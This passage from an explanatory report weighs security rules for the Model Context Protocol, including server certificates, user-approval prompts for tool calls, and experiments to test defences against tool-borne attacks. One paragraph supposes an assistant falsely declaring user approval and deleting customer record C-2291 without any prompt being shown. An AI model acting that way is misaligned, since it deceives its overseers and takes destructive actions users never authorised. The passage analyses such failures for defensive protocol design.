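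Certificates also give power to whoever issues them. Maloyan and Namiot would have platform vendors such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains run the authorities. A vendor could then make it harder for a competitor's server to reach users. Sharif would let anyone run an authority, but each client would have to choose which ones to trust. Xu (2026), in *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper*, describes a registry with a single root authority for each trust domain and admits that cryptography can't distinguish legitimate decisions from those made with a stolen root key or under captured governance. Even an honest authority could stop the company's work if it had an outage, because at Sharif's highest trust level clients must reject a server if they can't check whether its credential has been revoked.

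The case for stricter rules is stronger where they would set a safe default, because anyone can install a host and test its defaults. By the estimates in *When Neither Side Confirms*, the third requirement in the table would sharply reduce unapproved calls. If hosts skipped the prompt only for read-only tools, they would also catch tools that wrongly claim to be non-destructive, but users would see even more prompts.

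A common baseline would also stop each side from leaving the question to the other. The second requirement in the table would specify what a server does when it can't ask the user, and a tester could check the server's part of it. The maintainers could make the requirement precise by applying it to every tool that isn't annotated as read-only or non-destructive. Developers then couldn't avoid it by omitting the annotations, though they could still write false ones.

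Even a requirement that no server can check might help establish fault afterwards. If the assistant declared approval for the deletion of C-2291 when nobody had seen a prompt, the records server's log would contain a false statement from the host, and the customer could point to a broken rule. Under the present SHOULD, the host's developer can answer that leaving out the prompt was a considered exception.

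The rules on refusals and default prompts seem to be the best candidates for enforcement, because outsiders can test them without a certificate authority. Signatures could start as optional. Model Context Protocol's July release formalised a framework for extensions, so developers could try signed definitions before the maintainers decide whether to require them.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

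Whether MCP's weaknesses need a protocol fix is largely a factual question. Researchers could test this by repeating the AttestMCP experiment on current models, adding isolation, origin tags, message authentication and certificates one at a time. If isolation in the host produced most of the benefit, the case for certificates would be much weaker.

Researchers could also measure the effect of a stronger keyword by repeating Yang and colleagues' study to see whether SDK developers now implement the MUSTs first. A trial of signed definitions could show how many servers drop out and how often users have to approve changes. Experiments could test whether more prompts lead people to stop more dangerous calls or just to click faster.

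These studies would not settle every disagreement. People who agree on how many tasks strict isolation prevents may still disagree about whether the protection is worth it. Others may accept that platform vendors would run certificate authorities competently but object to giving them that control. The STDIO dispute between OX Security and Anthropic was of this kind, so further software tests would not resolve it.
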